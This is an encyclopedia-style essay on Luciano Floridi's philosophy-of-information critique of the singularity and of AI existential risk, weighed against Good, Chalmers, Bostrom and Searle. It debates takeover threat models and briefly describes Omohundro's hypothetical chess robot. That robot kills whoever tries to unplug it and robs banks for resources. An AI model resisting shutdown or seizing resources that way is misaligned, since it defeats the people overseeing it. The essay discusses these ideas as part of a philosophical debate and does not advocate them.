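# The philosophy-of-information critique of the singularity and AI existential risk

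## Background: the philosophy of information and the fear of superintelligent machines

Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about whether machines could exceed human intelligence, and whether people could still control them if they did. Luciano Floridi, the Italian philosopher who founded the philosophy of information, is among the best-known sceptics. He and several computer ethicists hold that the fear of such machines is implausible and distracts from harms AI already causes. AI risk researchers argue instead that advanced AI may pose an existential risk, and they study how to reduce it.

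The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. A permanent worldwide tyranny could therefore qualify, but a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Wikipedia quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it outperforms humans in only one domain.

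### Floridi and his field

Floridi made his name at Oxford, where he worked at the Oxford Internet Institute. He is now the founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center and also holds a chair at Bologna, according to *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview published by ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. He also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and says in the interview that its guidelines became the ethical framework of the EU's AI Act. He recalls that the group spent its time on bias, accountability and the governance of data, and had enough to discuss without considering a rogue superintelligence.

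Floridi (2010) dates the idea of a philosophy of information to the summer of 1998. The founding essay, *What Is the Philosophy of Information?* (Floridi, 2002), divides the field into two halves. One studies what information is, its basic principles, how it arises and moves, and how people use it. The other applies methods from computing and the information sciences to older philosophical questions, such as those about knowledge, mind or ethics. The field is distinct from information theory, the mathematical study of how to transmit data, which has little to do with what the data mean.

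The same essay contains an early sign of Floridi's attitude to large claims about AI. In 1978 the philosopher Aaron Sloman predicted that within a few years it would be fair to call any philosopher ignorant of AI professionally incompetent. Floridi calls the prediction over-optimistic, though "far from unjustified", and treats the philosophy of AI as a premature version of his own field. In his account, AI brought computational ideas into philosophy, but information was the better subject to build a discipline around.

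Information ethics, the moral side of this work, grew out of computer ethics. The name covers both a research community and a moral theory. The theory judges actions by their effects on the informational environment, so forging a record or destroying an archive counts as damage even if it distresses no one. Floridi calls this environment the infosphere. In 2002 he described it as the semantic environment in which millions of people spend their time, but he also uses the term more broadly for the whole environment of information, digital or not, in which people and machines act.

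His other main tool is the level of abstraction, which he borrowed from computer science and developed with the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi defines an "observable" as a variable with a set of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

Wine is one of his examples. A taster describes a bottle by its colour, acidity, sweetness and length. A buyer wants the maker, region, vintage and price. A cellar manager needs the serving temperature, the years in which to drink the wine, and the number of bottles left. All three descriptions are of the same wine and none is wrong, but the price cannot appear in the taster's description because the taster's set of observables does not include it.

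The method is meant to stop people from arguing past each other. Before asking whether a system has some property, one states which features one is observing and for what purpose. Floridi also applies the method to agency, arguing that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction used to describe it.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The fear that Floridi attacks has a specific argument behind it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, published it in 1965. Good called his subject an "ultraintelligent machine", which is the same idea as a superintelligence. His argument runs as follows:

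1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
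5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The whole problem of control lies in the proviso in the last step, which is easy to leave out. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the fullest philosophical treatment of the argument, omits it when quoting the passage. *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) quotes the passage in full. Good himself was hopeful, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

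David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, supplies the reasoning missing between steps 3 and 4. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. So if people designed the first such machine, it can design a successor more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

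Even so, each generation of machines could be more intelligent than the last without the total gain being large. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains add up to no more than twice the first, however many generations there are. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and Good's five steps do not guarantee this.

The steps describe what would follow if someone built the first machine, but they don't show that anyone will. Chalmers makes this explicit by splitting the argument into three premises: there will be AI at the human level, it will soon lead to AI above the human level, and that will soon lead to superintelligence. He qualifies each premise with the condition that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, gets in the way, and he allows centuries for the first. Floridi mainly attacks this first premise. He grants that superintelligence would put humanity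 in deep trouble if it appeared, but denies that there is any reason to expect it.

For the purposes of his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces. He reasons that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent. In Floridi's vocabulary, Chalmers has chosen a level of abstraction that includes behaviour but leaves out inner experience.

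### From Good to the warnings of 2014 and 2015

Turing had expressed the same worry before Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a 1951 text in which Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and, at some stage, to take control. Academics mostly ignored Good's article, according to Chalmers, and for decades the discussion took place in science fiction, popular books and internet forums.

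The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" to the subject in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread it in a popular book of 2005. Some writers use it loosely, for technological change too fast to predict, while Chalmers reserves it for the intelligence explosion Good described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credits Good with the essence of the runaway process but complains that he did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good imagined would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

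These writers' predictions have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also expected the first one to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

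Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. It describes several ways superintelligence might arise, argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and examines strategies for avoiding it. Not much of this was new, but The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic life.

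Famous people soon took up the theme. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In October he said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to summoning a demon. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short version of Good's argument when he told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, because it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while slow biological evolution held humans back (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent,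 and thought the danger would come a few decades later.

Floridi replied almost at once in a *Financial Times* column, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*. He agreed with Hawking that full AI could end the human race and added that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. A longer version, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, appeared in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association in 2015 and set out the two labels he has used ever since. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely, dangerous and the present generation's duty to manage. AItheists believe that computers cannot think and so raise no new philosophical problem. Floridi rejects both views. The initials in the title stand for "humanity at large", which he considers the real problem, rather than HAL, the murderous computer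 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Language models

Floridi first made these arguments before the language models that now dominate the debate existed. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, developers run it over an enormous body of text and compare each prediction with the actual next word. The error at each point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right word. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.1 if the model gave the right word 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this an immense number of times. The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant,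 so developers usually train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The grades may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates those raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

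Sceptics tend to stress the first stage of training, in which a model learns only which words follow which. AI risk researchers worry more about reinforcement learning, because it rewards whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted.

By December 2026 the strongest models also work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model plans, uses software tools and checks its results over many steps. These models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Floridi acknowledges that AI has come a long way. In the ISSNAF interview he says that it now does translation, medical diagnosis, the checking of legal documents and advanced mathematics, among other things, all "without understanding anything whatsoever".

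### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to four points.

- Understanding. Floridi holds that language models handle text without grasping any of it. Some of his opponents think the evidence now points the other way, and others, following Chalmers, think that the danger depends on what a system can do and not on whether it understands.
- Capability progress since 2020. As late as 2022 Floridi wrote that nothing in current or foreseeable computer science made superintelligence even remotely plausible. AI risk researchers see the years since as evidence against him. He sees machines that perform more tasks and are no closer to having minds.
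- Misuse or unintended behaviour. For Floridi the serious risk is that people will misuse, overuse or underuse the technology. AI risk researchers accept that misuse is dangerous but also fear systems that do great harm which nobody intended.
- Distraction. Floridi considers talk of superintelligence irresponsible because it draws attention from present problems. The subject does not dominate every account of AI ethics: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* puts it last of ten themes, after privacy, bias and employment among others. Whether concern about existential risk in fact takes attention or resources from such issues is an empirical question.

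## Why Floridi holds that superintelligence is possible in logic but implausible in fact

Floridi set out his case against superintelligence in the 2015 newsletter article, shortened it for the *Financial Times* in January 2016, and reworked it the same year for the magazine Aeon. The 2022 article is the longest version. The versions share many of the same jokes and the conclusion that true AI involves no contradiction, but nobody has any reason to expect it. "True AI" is his term for a machine with a mind like those in science fiction, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. He tends to treat true AI and superintelligence as a single prospect, which creates problems for several of his arguments.

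The Aeon essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. A visitor can panic about monsters, or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. Floridi aims to show that the monsters, which stand for superintelligent machines, are not there.

### The three dogmas

In 2015 Floridi ascribed three dogmas to singularitarians:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
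2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. A primary responsibility of the present generation is to ensure that this either does not happen or turns out well.

Floridi calls these dogmas because he thinks people hold them on faith, so that no evidence could count against them. By 2022 he had loosened the first to say that superintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible", and he wrote that only some believers expected it in the foreseeable future. This greatly widens the group of believers from the people in the 2015 wording, who make a fairly bold forecast, to anyone who does not rule superintelligence out, which on a literal reading includes Floridi.

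He also accuses singularitarians of choosing dates near enough to worry about but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong in their lifetimes. Some evidence supports this. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to two sceptics by MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, quotes one of them, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, on a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The review found a strong bias towards dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Bostrom had already made a similar point, remarking that a forecaster who predicts AI in two decades may have about that long left in their career.

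The first dogma nonetheless fits Bostrom poorly. A 2013 survey asked the most cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. MIRI reports median answers of a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and Bostrom thought these figures assigned too little probability to later dates. Chalmers allows for timescales of centuries. Kurzweil, who named 2029, fits the 2015 description much better. But the idea of an intelligence explosion also has academic defenders, and the philosopher David Thorstad lists Chalmers, Bostrom, Good and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among them.

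### The Four Horsemen and the teapot

Singularitarians sometimes put their claim as a conditional: if superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in danger. Floridi agrees, and even strengthens Hawking's "could" to "would", saying that we *would* be in deep trouble. He uses a comparison with the Four Horsemen to show that this conditional can be true even if superintelligence never appears.

The argument is sound, and it works against anyone who claims only that superintelligence would mean deep trouble if it arrived. But Floridi grants that claim, so he cannot later argue that superintelligence would be harmless. His dispute with Bostrom is therefore mostly about how likely superintelligence is.

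Floridi answers those who say superintelligence *could* develop that this "could" expresses only logical possibility, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction. In that sense, a relative you have never heard of could have just died and left you $10 million. Floridi likens it to the "could" in "you could be the first immortal human" and contrasts it with the one in "an earthquake could happen", said by someone living in Japan. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe in it.

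Some of his opponents do argue this way. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016), an angry reply to the *Financial Times* column, points out that we can't rule something out just because it hasn't happened yet, which is equally true of the teapot. Floridi also recalls a colleague who argued that since people were wrong to think flying impossible, they might be wrong about true AI too. Floridi rightly objected that the same argument could be made for anything, including immortality.

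*Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022), a literary study of Floridi and Bostrom, describes their whole disagreement in terms of logical possibility and plausibility. In Simeone's reading, Bostrom thinks logical possibility is enough to justify thinking about the risks, while Floridi insists on plausibility. This seems unfair to Bostrom, because Simeone also quotes Bostrom's remark that refusing to make probabilistic predictions would only hide the problem from view. Someone who thought bare possibility was enough would not need probabilities.

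Floridi says the teapot comparison holds unless someone can point to something in current or foreseeable computer science that makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. Chalmers had offered reasons of roughly this kind in 2010. The 2022 article cites books by Bostrom and Stuart Russell, but not Chalmers.

### Chalmers's reasons for expecting more than a teapot

The argument that Chalmers gives first starts from the brain:

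1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine, that is, to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour.
3. An emulation of that kind would be AI at the human level.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI.

Each premise is open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that the mind is partly non-physical and affects the brain in ways that no machine could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this strong version, though he considers the question open. Others, including John Searle, say that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone.

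The other argument is based on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. If a blind process could do this, then people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them. Our existence is therefore little evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In his reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He noted that intelligence seems to have evolved separately in octopuses, which is evidence, unaffected by this objection, that it is not so hard to evolve.

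Neither argument supports more than human-level intelligence. Chalmers admits that a better emulation of a brain is only a more faithful copy and need not be more intelligent. To argue for greater intelligence, he relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible in this sense, but machine learning probably is, because once a learning algorithm has produced a human-level system, its designers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

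He allows about a century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, a second century for whatever structure remains, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that such estimates "are not science".

Even so, the teapot comparison fails against Chalmers, because human brains are physical systems with human-level intelligence, whereas nobody has ever seen a teapot orbiting the sun. The existence of brains doesn't show that people will build something equivalent, or when, but it does show that human-level AI is more than logically possible. Superintelligence is more speculative, since it also requires that intelligence can exceed the human level and that there is a practical way to get there.

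### Nobody knows how to build it

Floridi's most serious argument is about engineering. He writes that we have no idea how to begin building true AI, partly because we understand so little about how our own brains and intelligence work. He also doubts that intelligence will turn out to be a single phenomenon. It annoys him when experts who share his scepticism say "not yet" or "not for a long time". To the best of our knowledge, he says, the right answer is "not now, not never". He compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, in that both are possible in logic but are not going to happen.

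Chalmers accepted a good part of the premise, writing in 2010 that the main obstacle was software and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. But he denied that builders must understand intelligence first. The engineer Igor Aleksander had objected that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that people could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy afterwards, and that artificial evolution and machine learning might take routes quite unlike the human one. Machine learning already works somewhat like this. The language models described above acquired their abilities in training, without their developers first having to work out how brains understand language.

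The fact that nobody knows how to build something also doesn't show that it will never be built. MIRI illustrates this with flight. In 1850 a scientifically literate person could look back on a long history of failed flying machines and reasonably doubt that anyone would succeed within 60 years. But they could not reasonably have concluded that powered flight was centuries away, because that would have required a good model of the problem, which nobody had. MIRI adds that with AI we may instead be in the position of someone in 1750, so the argument is no reason to expect AI soon.

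Floridi's colleague drew a conclusion about AI from past mistakes about flying, and Floridi was right to reject that inference. MIRI claims only that not knowing how to do something is different from knowing that it cannot be done, and Floridi's objection does not address that claim.

The same consideration affects Floridi's use of failed predictions. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. Such cases are good reasons to distrust confident forecasts about technology, including forecasts that something will never happen. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the review of 95 predictions, made this point to Brooks, who had used the same review to argue that everyone should relax.

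Chalmers anticipated the objection that intelligence is not a single thing. He restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without using the word "intelligence". This version requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps its possessor build systems with more of the same ability, and that tends to bring along other abilities people care about. He admits that whether it would bring them along is an open question.

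Floridi supports the engineering argument with a point about computation. Every computer is a version of the Turing machine, the abstract model Turing used to define what computers can calculate, and Floridi says that nobody seems able to explain how a "conscious, intelligent, empathic entity" might emerge from one. This may well be true, but it matters much more for true AI, which has a mind, than for superintelligence, which need only outperform people. The mathematical limits of Turing machines do not help his case much either. When another critic raised them, Chalmers replied that even if humans are no more powerful than Turing machines, everything from a mouse to Einstein fits within those limits, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the top of the range they allow.

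The engineering argument therefore justifies much uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence will arrive, but not the claim that it never will. In 2015, the argument would have justified considerable scepticism about anyone who named a year.

### Zeros and trees

Floridi argues that current and foreseeable technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero. He therefore rejects the view that today's machines have a little intelligence and will gain more, since adding zeros still gives zero. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later, after users had taught it to praise Hitler. He says Tay worked no better than a paper towel, soaking up whatever people threw at it.

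The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion rests entirely on the claim that the starting amount is exactly zero. By Floridi's own method of levels of abstraction, that amount depends on what one observes. It may be zero for understanding or inner experience, though his opponents dispute that, but Chalmers observes performance, which is above zero and has been rising. Floridi therefore cannot use a zero for understanding or inner experience to set a limit on performance.

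Even if the zero is right, the argument fails because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has, and adding up the parts does not show whether the whole has them. A single neuron understands nothing, and neither did the first living cells, but brains are made of neurons and descend from those cells.

Floridi offers a better analogy in the *Financial Times*, where he wrote that existing technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing to the top of a tree is a step towards the moon. The climber gets a little closer but can go no further. The idea comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the mistake the "first step fallacy", as Bishop notes in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. Floridi applies the idea to cars, saying he does not see how a superintelligence could evolve from the skills needed to park in a tight spot.

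Chalmers himself describes a long series of methods in the history of AI whose pioneers made optimistic predictions that ended in disappointment, and says that these failures ought to lower our expectations. So progress on a task is weak evidence of progress towards superintelligence, and it is a bad inference to argue directly from self-parking cars to machine domination.

But we can't use the image to identify which methods are trees. A climber can see where the trunk stops, while a researcher in the middle of a promising method can't see its limit. Parking is also a convenient example, because a car that parks better doesn't help anyone build better cars. Good's argument concerns the ability to design machines, where an improvement can contribute to the next one. A method is a tree in Dreyfus's sense if it reaches its limit before it gives machines that ability. A method that does give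 them the ability might still stall, but the parking example isn't evidence either way. Chalmers also notes that designers need not keep climbing from where they stand, since they can see a better region some way off and leap to it. The tree argument is a good warning about a kind of inference, but it doesn't prove that current methods lead nowhere.

### Turkeys and S-shaped curves

Floridi says that when other arguments run out, singularitarians turn to mathematics, usually Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 in 2014. If the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential may be S-shaped, fast at first and then slower until it stops.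 He adds in the newspaper column that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence.

This criticism is fair to make of some people, including The Next Web, which appealed to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" in its reply to Floridi. It also applies to the speed explosion, an argument the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose that human-level machines take two years to double computing speed. The faster machines then do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the following round in six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., never exceeds four years. This result assumes that each doubling takes no more work than the last, and Floridi's turkey example is a good reason to doubt that.

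Chalmers, however, regards hardware trends as a poor guide and keeps the speed explosion separate from the intelligence explosion. And an S-curve has a ceiling, whose height matters a great deal here. The standard S-curve has the formula

*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the rate of growth and *t*₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half of *L*. Long before *t*₀ the curve is almost the same as *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), an ordinary exponential. Someone with only the early data can estimate how fast it is growing, but many different ceilings fit those data nearly equally well. So the curve's shape gives no reason to think that machine ability will level off below the human level and not far above it. With turkeys we know roughly where the ceiling is, because we know something about the skeletons and hearts of birds. With intelligence, Chalmers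 thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum.

A stronger version of Floridi's objection is that the gains may shrink from one generation of machines to the next. Good's argument requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total increase levels off at about 21%.

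Chalmers says that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. His main evidence against them is that small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This evidence is weak because Turing drew on a great deal of earlier work, and one comparison between two people can't show how returns change over dozens of machine generations. Floridi's S-curve therefore refutes the idea of endless growth and leaves real doubt about Good's explosion. It does not show that machines will stay below the human level, or that ordinary human research could not take them above it.

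### How much probability precaution requires

None of this shows that superintelligence is likely. AI risk researchers often reply that it need not be likely, because the possible loss is so large. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. Chalmers argues that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. He concedes that their thinking may not improve the outcome, but says we cannot judge this without doing some of it first. MIRI says the work should start early because safety usually lags behind capability, so even 200 years until advanced AI would be too short if safe AI took 250.

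Floridi thinks the "better safe than sorry" argument would also justify carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. He is right that the argument fails for vampires. If a big enough imagined loss could justify precaution against any possibility, however remote, there would be no end to the precautions. The argument works only when there is some reason to think the probability is not negligible.

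However, Floridi concedes that if a machine like the Terminator were merely not yet possible, and would not be for a long time, "we should panic. Immediately." This goes further than Chalmers, who asks for a hundred researchers. So Floridi does not object to worrying about distant dangers, and he is calm only because he thinks such a machine will never exist. The arguments above, chiefly the one from engineering, are his grounds for that claim, but they establish much less. A person can accept everything that is sound in them and still put the chance of superintelligence this century at several percent or more, which is enough to justify research into the risk. More demanding precautions would require a better estimate.

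### AItheism and the quarrel with Searle

Floridi is just as dismissive of the opposite camp, the AItheists, although he likes them better. He describes them as people who overreact because singularity talk irritates them. They reason that AI is just computers, that computers are just Turing machines, and that Turing machines only manipulate symbols and so cannot think, know or be conscious. They conclude that genuine AI does not exist, and neither do any problems it might cause. Floridi summarises their advice as "relax and enjoy all these wonderful electric gadgets".

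He agrees with much of this. In his *Financial Times* column, he describes a Turing machine as having no understanding, no consciousness and less intelligence than a mouse. But he rejects the last step, from "machines don't think" to "there is nothing to discuss". Machines now outperform people at more and more tasks without thinking, and he considers this a revolution in how people see themselves, following those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Digital technology has also changed privacy, friendship, the conduct of war and the reach of national law. An argument about what computers cannot do has little bearing on these changes. He also complains that the list of things computers supposedly cannot do keeps changing.

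Floridi agrees with Turing that the question of whether machines can think is too meaningless to deserve discussion, and he criticizes both camps for discussing it. But he also says repeatedly that machines can't think, which is hard to reconcile with this view, since any answer to a meaningless question would be meaningless too.

The AItheist Floridi had most in mind was John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. In October 2014 Searle reviewed Floridi's book *The Fourth Revolution* together with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and attacked both. In passages that MIRI quotes, he argued against Bostrom that computers have no consciousness and therefore no real beliefs, desires or motives. He accepted that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but thought it unrealistic that machines would set out to destroy humanity for reasons of their own.

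Searle argued against Floridi that information cannot be a basic feature of reality, because it depends on conscious minds. In Searle's view, a book or a computer contains information only because somebody can interpret it. Floridi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books, calling Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He denied believing in unrealistic AI, and described smart technologies as ordinary artefacts "no cleverer than a toaster". He also denied having said that the world in itself is informational, claiming only that we now conceive of it in informational terms. To the argument that information depends on minds, he replied that some things depend partly on the object and partly on the observer. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but sand is never food for anyone. Floridi held that a train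 timetable is information in a similar way.

Searle was not persuaded. He quoted the book's suggestion that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", and called Floridi's new position trivial, since every conception of the world gives us information about it. Floridi can defend the wording, because the passage Searle quotes begins with the condition "once we interpret the latter informationally", which fits the more modest reading. The charge of triviality is harder to answer, and the comparison with food does not answer it.

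Searle and Floridi both hold that computers understand nothing, and both dismiss Bostrom's fears. But they disagree about what would follow if superintelligence arrived, though neither dwelt on this in their exchange. Searle thinks that even superintelligent computers would not pose the kind of danger Bostrom fears, because they would have no motives. Floridi is closer to Bostrom on this point. He thinks that such computers would put us in deep trouble, and denies only that they will appear.

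Floridi's portrait of the complacent AItheist doesn't fit everyone who shares Searle's view of computers. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, co-edited a volume on Searle's arguments that Floridi cites when describing AItheism. Bishop argues that computers can have no consciousness, genuine understanding or mathematical insight, and that a human working with an AI will therefore always be more powerful than the same AI alone. He still sees an existential danger in autonomous weapons, precisely because such systems are stupid and can escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. As a harmless example of such escalation, he cites two automatic pricing programs on Amazon that kept raising their prices in response to each other in 2011, until an out-of-print book about flies cost more than $23 million. Autonomous weapons on the border between North and South Korea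 might react to each other in the same way.

### How far other computer ethicists agree

Two of Floridi's colleagues, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli, shared his low opinion of the chatbots of 2008 in a paper the three wrote about that year's Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that try to pass as human. Floridi reports that some of the human judges did badly too, asking questions such as "do you like ice cream?" to which any answer would have been uninformative. It would be a stretch to read the paper as a view on whether superintelligence is possible.

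Rafael Capurro, another founder of information ethics, has followed the subject longer than Floridi has. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligences*, Capurro (2020) recounts how discussions began in the 1970s with the question of whether machines can think, then turned in the 1990s, with the rise of the internet, to distributed intelligence and its effects on social structures. Like Floridi, he treats those effects as central. But being more interested in society than in thinking machines is not an argument that such machines will never exist.

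*AI Anxiety* (2017), by the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio, is the work closest to Floridi's position. It traces the fear of runaway AI to three mistakes. First, people show what Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness when they look at the program and forget the people and institutions around it. A trading program does nothing of significance outside a stock exchange, and an exchange run entirely by bots, with nobody who wanted to make money and no companies behind the shares, would make no sense. Second, people confuse the autonomy of computers with that of humans. A program is autonomous if its programmers cannot predict exactly what it will do, but this is far from having free will and interests of its own. Third, futurists imagine the end of a technological path and ignore the many human decisions needed to reach it.

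Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A robot whose only goal is to play chess might kill a person who tried to unplug it, because it could not play chess once it was off. It might also break into computers and rob banks to get more resources for chess. Johnson and Verdicchio ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab anyone, the robot would need suitable limbs, sensors and software, and people would have had to supply these or give it the means to acquire them.

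The question is a good one about knives, but it has less force against the other half of the example, because breaking into computers takes only a network connection and enough skill, and people routinely give software network connections for ordinary reasons. More generally, people can make every decision that leads to a disaster without any of them intending it or being able to foresee it.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept part of this. Unlike Floridi, they do not say that superintelligence will never come, only that the path to it is far from clear and would require enormous technical leaps. They leave open whether human thought is a form of computation. They also say that "inadequately bounded" AI can escape human control, that this is already possible with some existing systems, and that switching the machines off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on them. They want anxiety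 about AI directed at the people who fund, design, test and deploy these systems, including those responsible for keeping AI under control.

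## AI as agency without intelligence

Floridi rejects the AItheists' view that mindless machines leave nothing to discuss, so he has to explain how machines that understand nothing can outperform people. He argues that they are a new kind of agent, an idea from work he did with Jeff Sanders a decade before he began attacking singularitarians. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) asked whether software can do good or evil, setting aside whether it has free will, feelings or a mind. This approach, which they called "mind-less morality", required a definition of an agent that mentions none of these.

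### Three criteria for an agent

For Floridi and Sanders, a system is an agent at a given level of abstraction if it has three properties:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

A system is interactive if some input changes its state. It is autonomous if its state can also change without input. It is adaptable if the rule that determines its next state from its current state and input can itself change, so that the same input in the same state later has a different result.

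An old-fashioned thermostat meets only the first criterion. It switches the heating on when the room cools, but it does nothing until the temperature changes, and its rule is always the same. Adding a clock that turns the heating down at night makes it autonomous, if we count the clock as part of the system. A "learning" thermostat also adjusts its own rule by working out from a household's habits when to heat the house, so it meets all three criteria.

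A chess engine is interactive, since its opponent's moves change its state. Many engines also keep calculating during the opponent's turn, which makes them autonomous. Adaptability depends on the engine's design and on whether it is still being trained. A conventional engine chooses moves by the same method in every game. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, changed its method constantly during training, but the method stayed fixed afterwards.

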